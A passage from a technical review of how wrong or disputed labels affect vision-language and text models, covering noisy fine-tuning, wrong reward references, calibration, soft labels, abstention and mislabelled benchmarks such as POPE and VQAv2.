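Another approach is to compare an example with others using its internal representations, the vectors a model computes from its inputs. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* introduces REFINE, which does this for the image alone, the text alone and the two combined. For each class, it finds which of these best separates that class from the others, then keeps an example if its vector fits its recorded class better than any other class. In tests on seven datasets, REFINE outperformed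 the other methods, but it requires a fixed list of classes, which written answers don't have.

### Noisy fine-tuning of text-only models

In text-only experiments, wrong answers also lower accuracy much more than other faults do. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three language models on classifying reviews as positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French. Flipping 20%, 30% and 40% of the review labels lowered the accuracy of Qwen2 with 0.5 billion parameters from 94.4% to 90.7%, 81.6% and 57.7%, respectively. With correct labels but typing errors in 40% of the reviews, its accuracy was 94.2%.

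Qwen2's drop at 40% suggests that the 50% threshold is not a safe limit. Translation was less affected. When the researchers replaced 40% of the reference translations with unrelated sentences, Llama 2's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell only from 52.0 to 50.4. Unrelated sentences differ too much from one another for the model to learn any one wrong translation in place of the right one.

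Some of these results are erratic, however. Llama 2 scored 52.2 on question answering with 30% of the answers replaced but 73.9 with 40%, so small differences between rows mean little.

When several people have labelled the data, a model can also learn whom to trust. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, give each annotator $i$ a reliability $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1, which the model learns during training. For a question with $K$ options, they treat the recorded label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess:

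$$P(\tilde{y} \mid Q, i) = \beta_i\, p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid Q) + \frac{1 - \beta_i}{K}.$$

An implausible label from an unreliable annotator then has little effect. If the model gives one of four options a probability of 2% and an annotator chooses that option, the label has about 7% of its usual effect when the annotator's reliability is 0.5, and about 60% when it is 0.95.

On three text datasets with real crowd labels, this method beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points. Ghiasvand and colleagues had combined the most and least reliable annotators, so the gain on a typical dataset would be smaller. Using the method on image instruction data would also require records of who gave which answer, and these are usually lost when answers are combined by majority vote.

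### Is the damage superficial?

Gou and colleagues call the damage "superficial", meaning that corrupted data encourages wrong answers without destroying the model's ability to give right ones. Their recovery results support this well. The text-only experiments support it less strongly. In those experiments, noise mostly changed the layers that carry information about the task, and the models' attention to different words stayed fairly stable.

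A model trained on 40,000 clean examples scored almost as well as one trained on 100,000, so the last 60,000 added little. Most of the model's abilities probably came from its language model, its image encoder and the earlier examples. Wrong answers might do more lasting damage when the model has to learn something new from the data, such as how to read an unfamiliar kind of chart, because it would have no earlier ability to recover. The experiment also did not test models with more than 8 billion parameters.

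The word "superficial" also describes how easily developers can undo the damage more than how much the damage matters to users. A model that scores 39.1 instead of 61.7 is much worse to use, even if disabling the right 1.4% of its weights would fix most of the problem.

GPT-4o's errors differ from natural ones. Gou and colleagues chose the corrupted examples at random, whereas people and models make more mistakes on blurred, crowded or ambiguous images. Every error contradicted the image, so the experiment can't measure the effect of vague answers or of true details too small for the image encoder to detect. GPT-4o also rewrote whole conversations, while a natural error may be a single invented object, such as a dog, in an otherwise accurate paragraph.

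Label errors matter especially where the model is already weak. *SIMIT* (2026) compares methods for training vision-language models partly by how far their label errors fall on questions that the base model already gets wrong. It argues that errors unrelated to the input can leave the best answer unchanged up to substantial error rates, while errors that match the model's own reinforce them. Self-validation would probably also fail on errors that match the model's own, because the model would have to reject answers it would give itself.

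These results could either overstate or understate the harm from natural errors. GPT-4o's answers are more thoroughly false than most real mistakes, but because they are placed at random, they are easier to detect and easier for correct answers to outweigh. Corruption ratios of 50% and 60% are also far above the error rates that audits have found in most instruction data.

### Wrong reference answers as rewards

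After instruction tuning, many developers continue with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program compares each one with a reference answer, and training makes the matching answers more likely. A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), gives answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

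where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers in the group. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

In reinforcement learning, a wrong reference answer does harm only if the model sometimes gives that answer. Suppose a model is asked the color of a red traffic light eight times and answers "red" six times and "green" twice. If the reference is "green", each "green" has an advantage of +1.73 and each "red" has one of −0.58, so training pushes the model toward the error. If the reference is "purple", all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the example, whereas instruction tuning would still train it to say "purple".

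In *From Exploration to Exploitation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training with images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, to locate items on 500 screenshots and to identify 37 breeds of pet from four photographs of each. To create wrong reference answers, they moved the target box to a random place that didn't overlap the true one, or picked another breed at random.

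| Share of wrong references | Locating screen items | Identifying pets |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| 0% | 82.2% | 70.7% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| 50% | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 71.0% | 54.7% |

When half of the references were wrong, the model kept about half of its improvement on screenshots and 81% of its improvement on pets. Random errors on pets are spread across 36 wrong breeds, so the right breed should remain the most common reference until about 97% of the references are wrong. When all of the references were wrong, accuracy fell below its starting point on pets but not on screenshots, probably because the model sometimes names the wrong breed but seldom points to a random empty part of a screen, so it was rarely rewarded for wrong locations.

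Xu and colleagues also changed the training to encourage varied answers at first and confident ones later. When half of the reference answers were wrong, this raised accuracy on screenshots from 76.2% to 80.2%, or 20 more correct answers on the 500-image test. It made no difference on pets.

The remaining experiments use only text. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared wrong reference answers that a model would produce itself with ones it almost never would. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics problems. Before training, it averaged 24.8 on six tests. When 10% of the references were strings the model was unlikely to write, training raised the average to 44.5. When 10% were the model's own wrong answers, the average rose only to 38.2. At 90%, the averages were 36.2 and 21.7, the second of which is lower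 than before training.

Small-loss selection did more damage in reinforcement learning than in instruction tuning. With half of the references replaced by the model's own errors, it cut the average from 35.5 to 18.1. In reinforcement learning, a low loss often means that all the sampled answers earned the same reward, so the method kept examples the model could learn little from.

Yang and colleagues instead replaced a reference answer with the model's most common answer once that answer had stayed the same and become more frequent during training. This raised the average to 41.9. The method works only if the right answer becomes more frequent despite the wrong reference, and it could also replace a reference with an error that the model makes persistently.

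Tolerance for wrong answers also depends on the model and task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the model's most frequent wrong answer as the false reference. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong references in mathematics and science, but on problems about graphs, both Qwen and Llama got worse when 50% were wrong.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether moderate noise matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code and sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of attempts. Its average score stayed within one point of clean training when they did this up to 20% of the time, and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. Reversing the results reverses every advantage, so if it happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

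$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

When 30% of the signals are reversed, the model still receives 40% of the correct signal on average, and at 50% the correct and reversed signals cancel out. But Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem. A wrong reference answer in a dataset stays wrong on every pass, so their result is weak evidence about that kind of error. Their confidence intervals also include accuracy losses of several points.

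In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used wrong answers that don't change. Earlier researchers had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong mathematics answers performed within 5% of one trained on right answers. Zhu and Kang checked those wrong answers with GPT-5 models and by hand, and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checking program had failed to recognize an equivalent expression.

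Training only on wrong answers lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points compared with training on clean data. Even 10% wrong answers lowered it by 1.5 points on average. Five modified training methods helped little when half the answers were wrong. The wrong answers came from the same model that was being trained, so it could easily reproduce them, and it received more than twice as much reward on the wrong reference answers as on the right ones.

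Zhu and Kang also tested natural human errors, using questions that a model must turn into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 training examples and trained five models on both the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original errors. The 62% share of faulty examples is close to the highest corruption ratio Gou and colleagues tested, but the drop in accuracy is much smaller than the 22.6 points they found. The tasks and training methods differ too much to say how much of that gap comes from the errors themselves.

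## What label errors do to a model's confidence

Training on a wrong target answer can change the probability a model gives its most probable answer without changing which answer that is. This matters to anyone who uses that probability to decide which answers to trust. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

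The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{N_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $N_m$ is the number of answers in bin $B_m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share that are right, and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. The table shows the calculation for 100 invented answers in three bins.

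| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 60% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.0 |
| 80–100% | 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 8.5 points, or 0.085. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident.

### Probabilities and stated confidence

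The confidence in this formula can be the probability the model assigns to its answer's tokens, or a number it writes when asked for its confidence. Instruction tuning changes token probabilities directly, through the loss. The written number is generated text, so label noise affects it only indirectly unless the target answers include such numbers.

Token probabilities are hard to interpret for free-form answers. If a model gives "taxi" a probability of 50% and "cab" 45%, it assigns 95% to the same meaning, but its top answer has a probability of only 50%. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem.

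A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can differ greatly in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares the two in two small models on degraded images. It scores each measure by the probability that a random right answer gets more confidence than a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Token probabilities scored as high as 0.99, while the same model's stated confidence was no better than chance.

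Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) also found in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that stated confidence depends little on the reasoning before it. A model can correct itself repeatedly, reach a wrong answer and still report high confidence. Training meant to improve calibration can make this worse. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) reports that stated confidence is systematically too high, though less so in models trained to reason about images than in instruction-tuned ones.

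### Flipped, mistaken and outvoted answers

Training loss is lowest when a model's token probabilities match the proportions of answers in its training data, so label errors shift those probabilities. For example, if close-up photographs of red traffic lights are paired with the question "Is the light red?" and 20% of the answers are flipped to "no" at random, the best-fitting model gives "yes" a probability of 80%. "Yes" is the right answer for every new photograph of this kind, so the model is underconfident by 20 percentage points. A developer who shows users only answers with at least 90% confidence would discard all of these correct answers.

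This holds for a model that learns the group's average. If it memorizes the flipped examples instead, its confidence on new photographs may be quite different.

Suppose annotators mistake distant red lights for green ones and answer "no" 80% of the time. A model that can recognize distant lights will answer "no" with 80% confidence and always be wrong. If the annotators make the mistake every time, the model's confidence will approach 100%.

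ECE can miss underconfidence and overconfidence when they occur together. If a model answers with 80% confidence every time on a test of 400 close-up lights and 100 distant ones, and gets 400 answers right, its ECE is zero, even if it is underconfident on every close-up light and badly overconfident on every distant one.

When people disagree, training on even a careful majority vote can make a model overconfident. Suppose six of ten annotators say that a picture looks scary and four say it doesn't. If every similar picture gets the same split, the majority label is always "yes", and the model learns to answer "yes" with nearly 100% confidence, even though a person chosen at random would agree only 60% of the time.

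Real votes vary from picture to picture. If each annotator has a 60% chance of saying "yes" and a coin toss breaks ties, the target is "yes" about 73% of the time with ten annotators and about 92% with fifty. Adding annotators makes the vote more reliable but moves the model's confidence further from the share of people who agree.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the effect with a small network and artificial data. Annotators split 70 to 30 on one of three groups of points, and the majority label always won the vote. After training the network on the winning labels, the researchers applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a number $T$ chosen to fit a separate set of labels. A $T$ below 1 raises confidence, and one above 1 lowers it.

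The temperature that best fit the votes was $T = 0.62$. It cut the expected calibration error (ECE) against the votes from 3.25% to 1.11%, so a developer who saw only the votes would have thought the model had improved. But it raised the ECE against individual annotators' answers from 6.26% to 9.64%.

Random errors in the labels used for this kind of adjustment can have the opposite effect. *IntroConformal* (2026) tests a filter that withholds claims by LLaVA-1.5 when their confidence falls below a threshold, which is set using labelled claims. Flipping 15% of those labels raised the filter's abstention rate from 25% to 77%, although LLaVA's training data stayed the same.

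### Do models hesitate where people disagree?

Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2024), in *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, compared two older models, BEiT3 and LXMERT, with the ten people who annotated each VQAv2 question. They tested BEiT3 on 3,248 questions that had received more than one distinct answer, and split these into thirds by how sure the annotators said they were. BEiT3's accuracy was 92.1% where annotators were most sure and 75.9% where they were least sure.

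They then used temperature scaling in two ways. Fitting BEiT3's confidence to its accuracy cut its ECE from 0.094 to 0.039, but its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human answers rose from 1.701 to 3.232. A lower divergence means the two distributions are closer. Fitting its confidence to the human answers instead lowered the divergence to 0.647.

VQA's scoring rule may explain part of this conflict. An answer gets full marks if at least three annotators gave it, so when annotators split 6 to 4, both answers score 100%. A model that gives them probabilities of 60% and 40% therefore looks underconfident, and fitting its confidence to the scores moves it away from the annotators' split.

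The way Lan, Frassinelli and Plank built the human distribution probably exaggerates the gap. For each answer, they averaged the confidence of the annotators who gave it but ignored how many did. If nine sure annotators answer "green" and one sure annotator answers "yellow", the two answers get equal weight. A model that gives "green" 90% would look overconfident even though it matches the votes exactly.

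In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and compared their predictions with labels from about 50 people per test image. On 50.4% of the images, all eight models agreed while the people did not. This figure makes the mismatch look worse than it is, because a single dissenter is enough for an image to count as disputed. Across this dataset and one of facial expressions, the rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, so the models tended to be more uncertain on disputed images, but not reliably.

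In 2025, Lan and colleagues extended the comparison to instruction-tuned models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. They trained each model on questions that annotators had answered with high, medium or low confidence. The low-confidence questions produced the worst models, and adding them to the others reduced accuracy. But the accuracy measure multiplies the usual VQA score by the annotators' confidence. The usual score barely changed, so the result is weak evidence that uncertain questions harm a model.

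### Before and after instruction tuning

*Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration before and after instruction tuning, using token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The table gives accuracy and confidence on MMBench, and ECE on both MMBench and SEED-Bench.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE, MMBench | ECE, SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
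| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 54.2% → 74.1% | 44.8% → 75.7% | 0.118 → 0.075 | 0.075 → 0.105 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 63.6% → 74.1% | 42.3% → 83.6% | 0.235 → 0.101 | 0.101 → 0.139 |
| Qwen-VL | 74.2% → 76.2% | 60.4% → 75.5% | 0.137 → 0.079 | 0.072 → 0.071 |

On MMBench, confidence rose more than accuracy in all three models. They had been underconfident, so this reduced their ECE, but the larger LLaVA ended up overconfident by almost 10 points. On SEED-Bench, its confidence went from 8 points too low to 14 points too high. LLaVA's connector had been trained only on captions before instruction tuning, so the unfamiliar question format may explain some of the initial underconfidence.

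Instruction tuning harms calibration more in text-only models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models with and without it. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%.

Neither comparison isolates label noise, because instruction tuning also changes a model's abilities and the form of its answers. A direct test would corrupt a known share of the target answers in image instruction data and measure calibration at each corruption ratio. Gou and colleagues trained models that would suit this test, but they mainly compared benchmark scores.

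The predictions about random flips and systematic errors therefore rest on the mathematics of the loss. The effect of majority votes has experimental support, but mostly from classifiers.

### Training on all the answers

If votes hide disagreement, developers can train on the full distribution of answers, known as soft labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had 480 people relabel images of digits, with about six annotations per image. Some were handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and others were ambiguous digits generated by a model. To separate the benefit of soft labels from that of correcting wrong labels, they also trained models on the new majority votes. The table shows results for LeNet, a small classifier, on images that people disagreed about.

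| Training target | Accuracy, handwritten | KL divergence, handwritten | Accuracy, generated | KL divergence, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 73.9% | 2.21 | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| New majority vote | 73.7% | 1.66 | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Soft labels | 76.6% | 0.67 | 65.1% | 0.48 |

Soft labels improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points over the majority vote and brought the model's probabilities much closer to the human answers. The original labels for the generated digits were also soft, but a model had produced them, and they matched human judgment poorly. Soft labels help only if they spread probability over the answers that people consider plausible.

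Developers can train a model on the distribution of annotators' answers even though instruction data gives one answer per example. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) trained classifiers on individual annotators' votes as ordinary labels. This worked as well as training on soft labels. Both methods had a smoothed expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for majority votes. With only a few annotators per image, individual votes gave better probabilities than soft labels.

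Suppose a dataset asks whether a picture is scary ten times, with the answer "yes" six times and "no" four times. The best-fitting model would assign "yes" a probability of 60%. Such contradictions are useful when people really see a picture differently, but they would be harmful if the question were how many pedestrians a picture shows and four annotators had miscounted.

Lan and colleagues tried a related method on instruction-tuned vision-language models. They added terms to the loss that pull the model's probabilities toward the human answers. They also selected examples and had the model write some of the labels. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the KL divergence from the human answers fell from 0.82 to 0.64 on VQAv2 and from 1.75 to 1.59 on VizWiz. Replacing their loss with the ordinary one lowered confidence-weighted accuracy on VQAv2 from 76.8% to 72.4%.

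These gains seem to depend heavily on how much weight the added terms get. On VQAv2, the four other reported settings gave KL divergences between 0.98 and 1.21, all worse than the original model's 0.82. The human distribution also ignores how many annotators gave each answer, so the experiment does not directly test training on vote shares.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing requires no extra annotations. It moves a small share $\beta$ of the target probability from the recorded answer $y$ to all $K$ options equally:

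$$\text{target}(k) = (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[k = y] + \frac{\beta}{K},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k = y]$ is 1 for the recorded answer and 0 for the others. With two options and $\beta = 0.1$, the targets become 95% and 5%.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tested label smoothing during instruction tuning of text-only models. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ECE of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.050 to 0.012 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, while its accuracy fell from 65.1% to 64.6%. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters was far more overconfident before smoothing, and its ECE fell from 0.341 to 0.020 at nearly the same accuracy. Smoothing helped the smaller Llama 3 models much less. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models' large vocabularies and small internal vectors, which limit how overconfident they can become.

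Smoothing is poorly suited to the label errors in the traffic-light and scary-picture examples. With 20% random flips, it would lower the model's confidence from 80% to 77%, though the model is already underconfident. Where every target is wrong, it would lower confidence from 100% to 95%. The model would also be 95% confident about a picture that always gets a 6-to-4 vote, when it should be 60% confident. Smoothing can reduce general overconfidence, but it can't target the specific questions on which the model should be less sure.

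### Teaching a model to decline

For some questions, the only right answer is that the image doesn't show what the question asks about. Models rarely give this answer unprompted. Chen, Hu and colleagues asked the smaller LLaVA-1.5 each MMBench question ten times and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. The model declined none of the 2,292 unknown questions. When the prompt invited it to decline questions it couldn't answer, it declined 627 of the unknown questions, but also 150 of the 2,085 known ones.

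*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) introduces a more careful test built from unedited photographs. The test excludes questions whose wording reveals whether they can be answered, and it has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Eight open models declined only 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and three closed models declined 16.3%.

When He and Chen asked the models outright whether each question could be answered, these figures rose to 78.0% and 94.9%. The models also became too cautious. The open ones wrongly rejected 23% of the answerable questions, and the closed ones 32%.

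The models' internal representations also separated the two kinds of question well, even when the models answered both. He and Chen suggest that ordinary training rewards giving an answer regardless of the evidence. This is plausible, because a model trained on hardly any examples of declining to answer is unlikely to learn to decline.

One study trained Qwen2.5-VL models on 1,226 examples. For about half of them, the right answer was a refusal with an explanation. The model first had to write a token for "answer" or "decline", and extra loss terms pushed it to choose clearly and follow its choice. The share of test questions on which it correctly chose whether to answer rose from 56.7% to 86.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 59.3% to 88.7% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Always answering would score 50%. The gains come from the examples and the extra loss terms together, and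 the test has only 300 questions.

Refusals can be mislabelled too. He and Chen used AI models to write and check their examples, and a manual check of 100 test questions found 93% of the annotations correct. When a target answer declines a question that the photograph answers, it trains the model to withhold visible information. A conversion script could produce many such targets if it treated every unlabelled bicycle as absent from the picture.

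## How wrong labels in tests distort the measured effect

A test label is the answer that a benchmark counts as correct. Researchers often take test labels from the same sources as training data, so both can contain the same errors. POPE's labels come from COCO's object annotations, which were also used to generate LLaVA-Instruct with GPT-4. VQAv2's training and validation answers come from the same crowd-labelling procedure. If COCO's annotators regularly mistake one object for another, a model can learn the mistake from the training labels and be marked correct for repeating it on the test images.

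### How a worse model can score higher

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of a benchmark's labels is wrong. If a model is right on a share $s$ of the correctly labelled items and matches a share $m$ of the wrong labels, its score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\varepsilon)\,s + \varepsilon\, m.$$

The table compares two models, A and B, on a test with 5% wrong labels. A could be a model trained on cleaned data, and B the same model trained on the original data.

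| Model | Right on correctly labelled items | Matches wrong labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 90.8% |
| B | 94% | 60% | 92.3% |

Model B scores about 1.5 points higher than Model A because it matches more of the wrong labels, even though it is less accurate on the correctly labelled items. If these are yes/no questions, any answer that differs from a wrong label is correct. Model A's true accuracy is then 94.8% and B's is 91.3%, so A is about 3.5 points more accurate.

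With these values of $s$ and $m$, B overtakes A once about 2% of the labels are wrong. If both models matched the wrong labels equally often, A would stay ahead and its lead would shrink only slightly.

### POPE with corrected labels

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled the POPE object test, which comes in three variants. Each variant asks six questions about each of 500 photographs from COCO's validation set. Three ask about objects that COCO's annotators labelled in the photograph, so the test label is "yes". The other three ask about objects they didn't label, so the label is "no". The "yes" questions are the same in all three variants, but the unlabelled objects are chosen differently. One variant picks them at random, the "popular" variant uses the most common objects in the dataset, and the "adversarial" variant uses objects that often appear alongside those in the photograph.

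Two people looked at all the photographs again and agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question.

| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (all variants) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random objects | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular objects | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial objects | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The wrong "no" labels come from objects that COCO's annotators missed, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. These errors are rarer for randomly chosen objects than for objects likely to be in the scene.

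The error rate for "yes" is more surprising because COCO is known for leaving objects unlabelled. Its annotators labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. COCO counted a category as present if a single worker marked it, which may have let in more mistakes. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear.

On average, 5.5% of the labels in a variant are wrong and another 9% are ambiguous. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) gives a lower combined estimate of nearly 10%. Its audit focused on questions where nearly all models' answers differ from the label, and used a control sample to estimate the error rate among the remaining questions.

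Neuhaus and Hein then corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 open models again. POPE's main measure is the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of present objects that the model reports, $FP$ the number of absent objects it reports, and $FN$ the number of present objects it misses. The table shows five of the models, with F1 averaged over the three variants. The last column is an estimate from the published counts of how often each model had answered "yes" where the original "yes" label was wrong or ambiguous.

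| Model | F1, original labels | F1, corrected labels | "Yes" where the label was wrong or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) | 73% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) | 53% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 89.3% (7th) | 89.8% (16th) | 72% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) | 46% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) | 41% |

The models that rose in the ranking had more often answered "no" where the label was a faulty "yes". Ovis2-4B seemed to miss 206 objects per variant with the original labels, but only 56 with the corrected ones. For InternVL2.5-26B, the number fell from 98 to 12. The number of absent objects each model reported hardly changed, at about 85 for Ovis2-4B and 215 for InternVL2.5-26B. The original labels had therefore hidden much of Ovis2-4B's advantage by counting its correct answers about objects such as scooters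 and parsley as errors.

This doesn't prove that InternVL2.5-26B learned COCO's mistakes in training. The model also reports far more objects that really are absent, so it may answer "yes" too readily. Either way, a test with many wrong "yes" labels raises its score.

Correcting the labels also nearly doubled most models' hallucination counts on the random variant, from 24 to 49 for Ovis2-4B. The models had answered "yes" about some absent objects that the original labels wrongly marked as present, so about half of their hallucinations on this variant had been scored as correct answers.

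### Visual questions that can't be answered

Some test questions have no correct label because the picture doesn't determine the answer. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found many such questions in VQAv2. They revised parts of 15 benchmarks to make "platinum" benchmarks, in which every remaining question should have a clear, correct answer, so a perfect model could score 100%.

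For the 14 text benchmarks, the researchers inspected only the questions that at least one of several leading models got wrong. This saves a lot of work, but it misses wrong labels that all the models match, so the models still get credit for a shared mistake. For VQAv2, they relabelled every question they used by hand, because the original has ten crowd answers per question instead of one. They used only yes/no questions, because open questions more often have several good answers.

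Vendrow and colleagues removed both questions in a VQAv2 pair if either was ambiguous, to keep the dataset's pairs of similar photographs intact. This reduced 600 questions to 248. The rejected questions included "Do these people know each other?", "Was this taken during the summertime?" and one about whether a man who was using both hands was right-handed.

They removed both questions in a pair if either was ambiguous, so the 59% they removed may include good questions. The true share of ambiguous questions is between about 29%, if only one question in each rejected pair was ambiguous, and 59%, if both always were.

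The 12 models that could take images still made between 6 and 29 errors on the remaining 248 questions, or 2% to 12%. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o made 6, and GPT-4o mini made 29. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that bad labels weren't the only reason the models scored below 100%.

Vendrow and colleagues don't report how many apparent errors on VQAv2 disappeared, because the original scoring gives partial credit and has no single right answer to compare with. In the text benchmarks, for which they do report this, faulty questions and labels accounted for about three quarters of apparent errors on SVAMP, a set of simple mathematics problems, but only 10% on a test of what pronouns refer to. The share evidently depends on the benchmark, so the text results can't provide an estimate for VQAv2.

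### Tests built from questions that models fail

When models do too well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one by keeping only the examples that models get wrong. But a correct answer is also marked wrong when the label is wrong. Guo measured how strongly this selection favors mislabeled examples.

Guo gave six vision-language models 50,000 validation questions from VQAv2 and compared each answer with the official one. For 19% of the questions, the official answer was disputed, meaning that fewer than half of the annotators supported it. Among the questions that a single model failed, the median share of disputed questions was 44%. It rose to 59% for questions that three models failed and to 66% for questions that all six failed.

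The type of question makes a large difference.

| Type of answer | Disputed, all questions | Disputed, questions all six models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.2% | 1% |
| Number | 20% | 52% |
| Other | 34% | 79% |

A disputed answer may still be correct. For a question about why an animal has a certain stripe, the official answer is "photoshop", given by one annotator, while the models' answers included "camouflage" and "genetics". For a question about what a man is doing, the official answer is "dissecting worm", and one model answered "Examining specimen". A test built from such questions would mostly measure whether a model can guess one annotator's choice of words.

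A more lenient rule didn't solve the problem. When Guo counted a model as failing only if fewer than three annotators had given its answer, 77% of the questions that all six models failed had disputed official answers.

The effect follows from simple arithmetic. Let $\pi$ be the share of bad labels in the original set, $c$ the share of those that survive the selection, and $f$ the share of all items that survive. The share of bad labels in the new test is

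$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

On 13.4% of the VQAv2 questions, all six models failed. Disputed questions made up 19% of the full set ($\pi$) and 66% of the questions that all six models failed ($\theta$). This means that about 47% of the disputed questions were in the failed group, compared with fewer than 6% of the others.

People have relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so Guo could count wrong labels there directly instead of disagreements. Of the 1,892 images on which all 66 classifiers were marked wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. For 71% of the 1,892, at least one classifier had named something that was in the picture. Only 11% were the hard examples a test builder would want, with a correct label and a single labelled object that no classifier recognized.

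Wrong labels affect some conclusions more than others. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo added the correct answers to the accepted ones, the best classifier's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. But when Guo accepted only classes that were in the picture, and left out pictures without any ImageNet class, its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The classifier gained credit for 26% of the answers previously marked wrong, but lost credit for 13% of those previously marked right because they named objects that weren't there. The ten best classifiers moved by at most two places in the ranking.

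AdVQA is one of two published tests that are exceptions to the pattern. People wrote its questions to fool a model, and Guo expected more disputed answers than in VQAv2. The share was lower, at 10.5% compared with 19.2% in VQAv2. AdVQA's builders had shown each question to at least two other people and kept it only if at least two judged that it could be answered from the image.

ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older classifier got wrong, also has no more wrong labels than ImageNet itself. One annotator, who didn't see any model's answers, found that 10% of the labels they could judge were wrong. This evidence is weaker, because the annotator looked at only 200 images and couldn't decide about 60 of them. The share of wrong labels in the sample could be anywhere from 7%, if all the undecided labels are right, to 37%, if they are all wrong.

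People also reviewed ImageNet-A after the selection, keeping clear pictures of single objects. When Guo applied a similar selection to ImageNet without this review, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24%. Human review seems able to remove most of the wrong labels that the selection collects.

### ImageNet and the tests derived from it

Guo's count of wrong ImageNet labels relies on *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026). They trained seven annotators to draw a box around every object that stood out in a validation image and label it with one or more ImageNet classes. A third of the images contained objects from several classes, and 3.8% contained objects from none of them.

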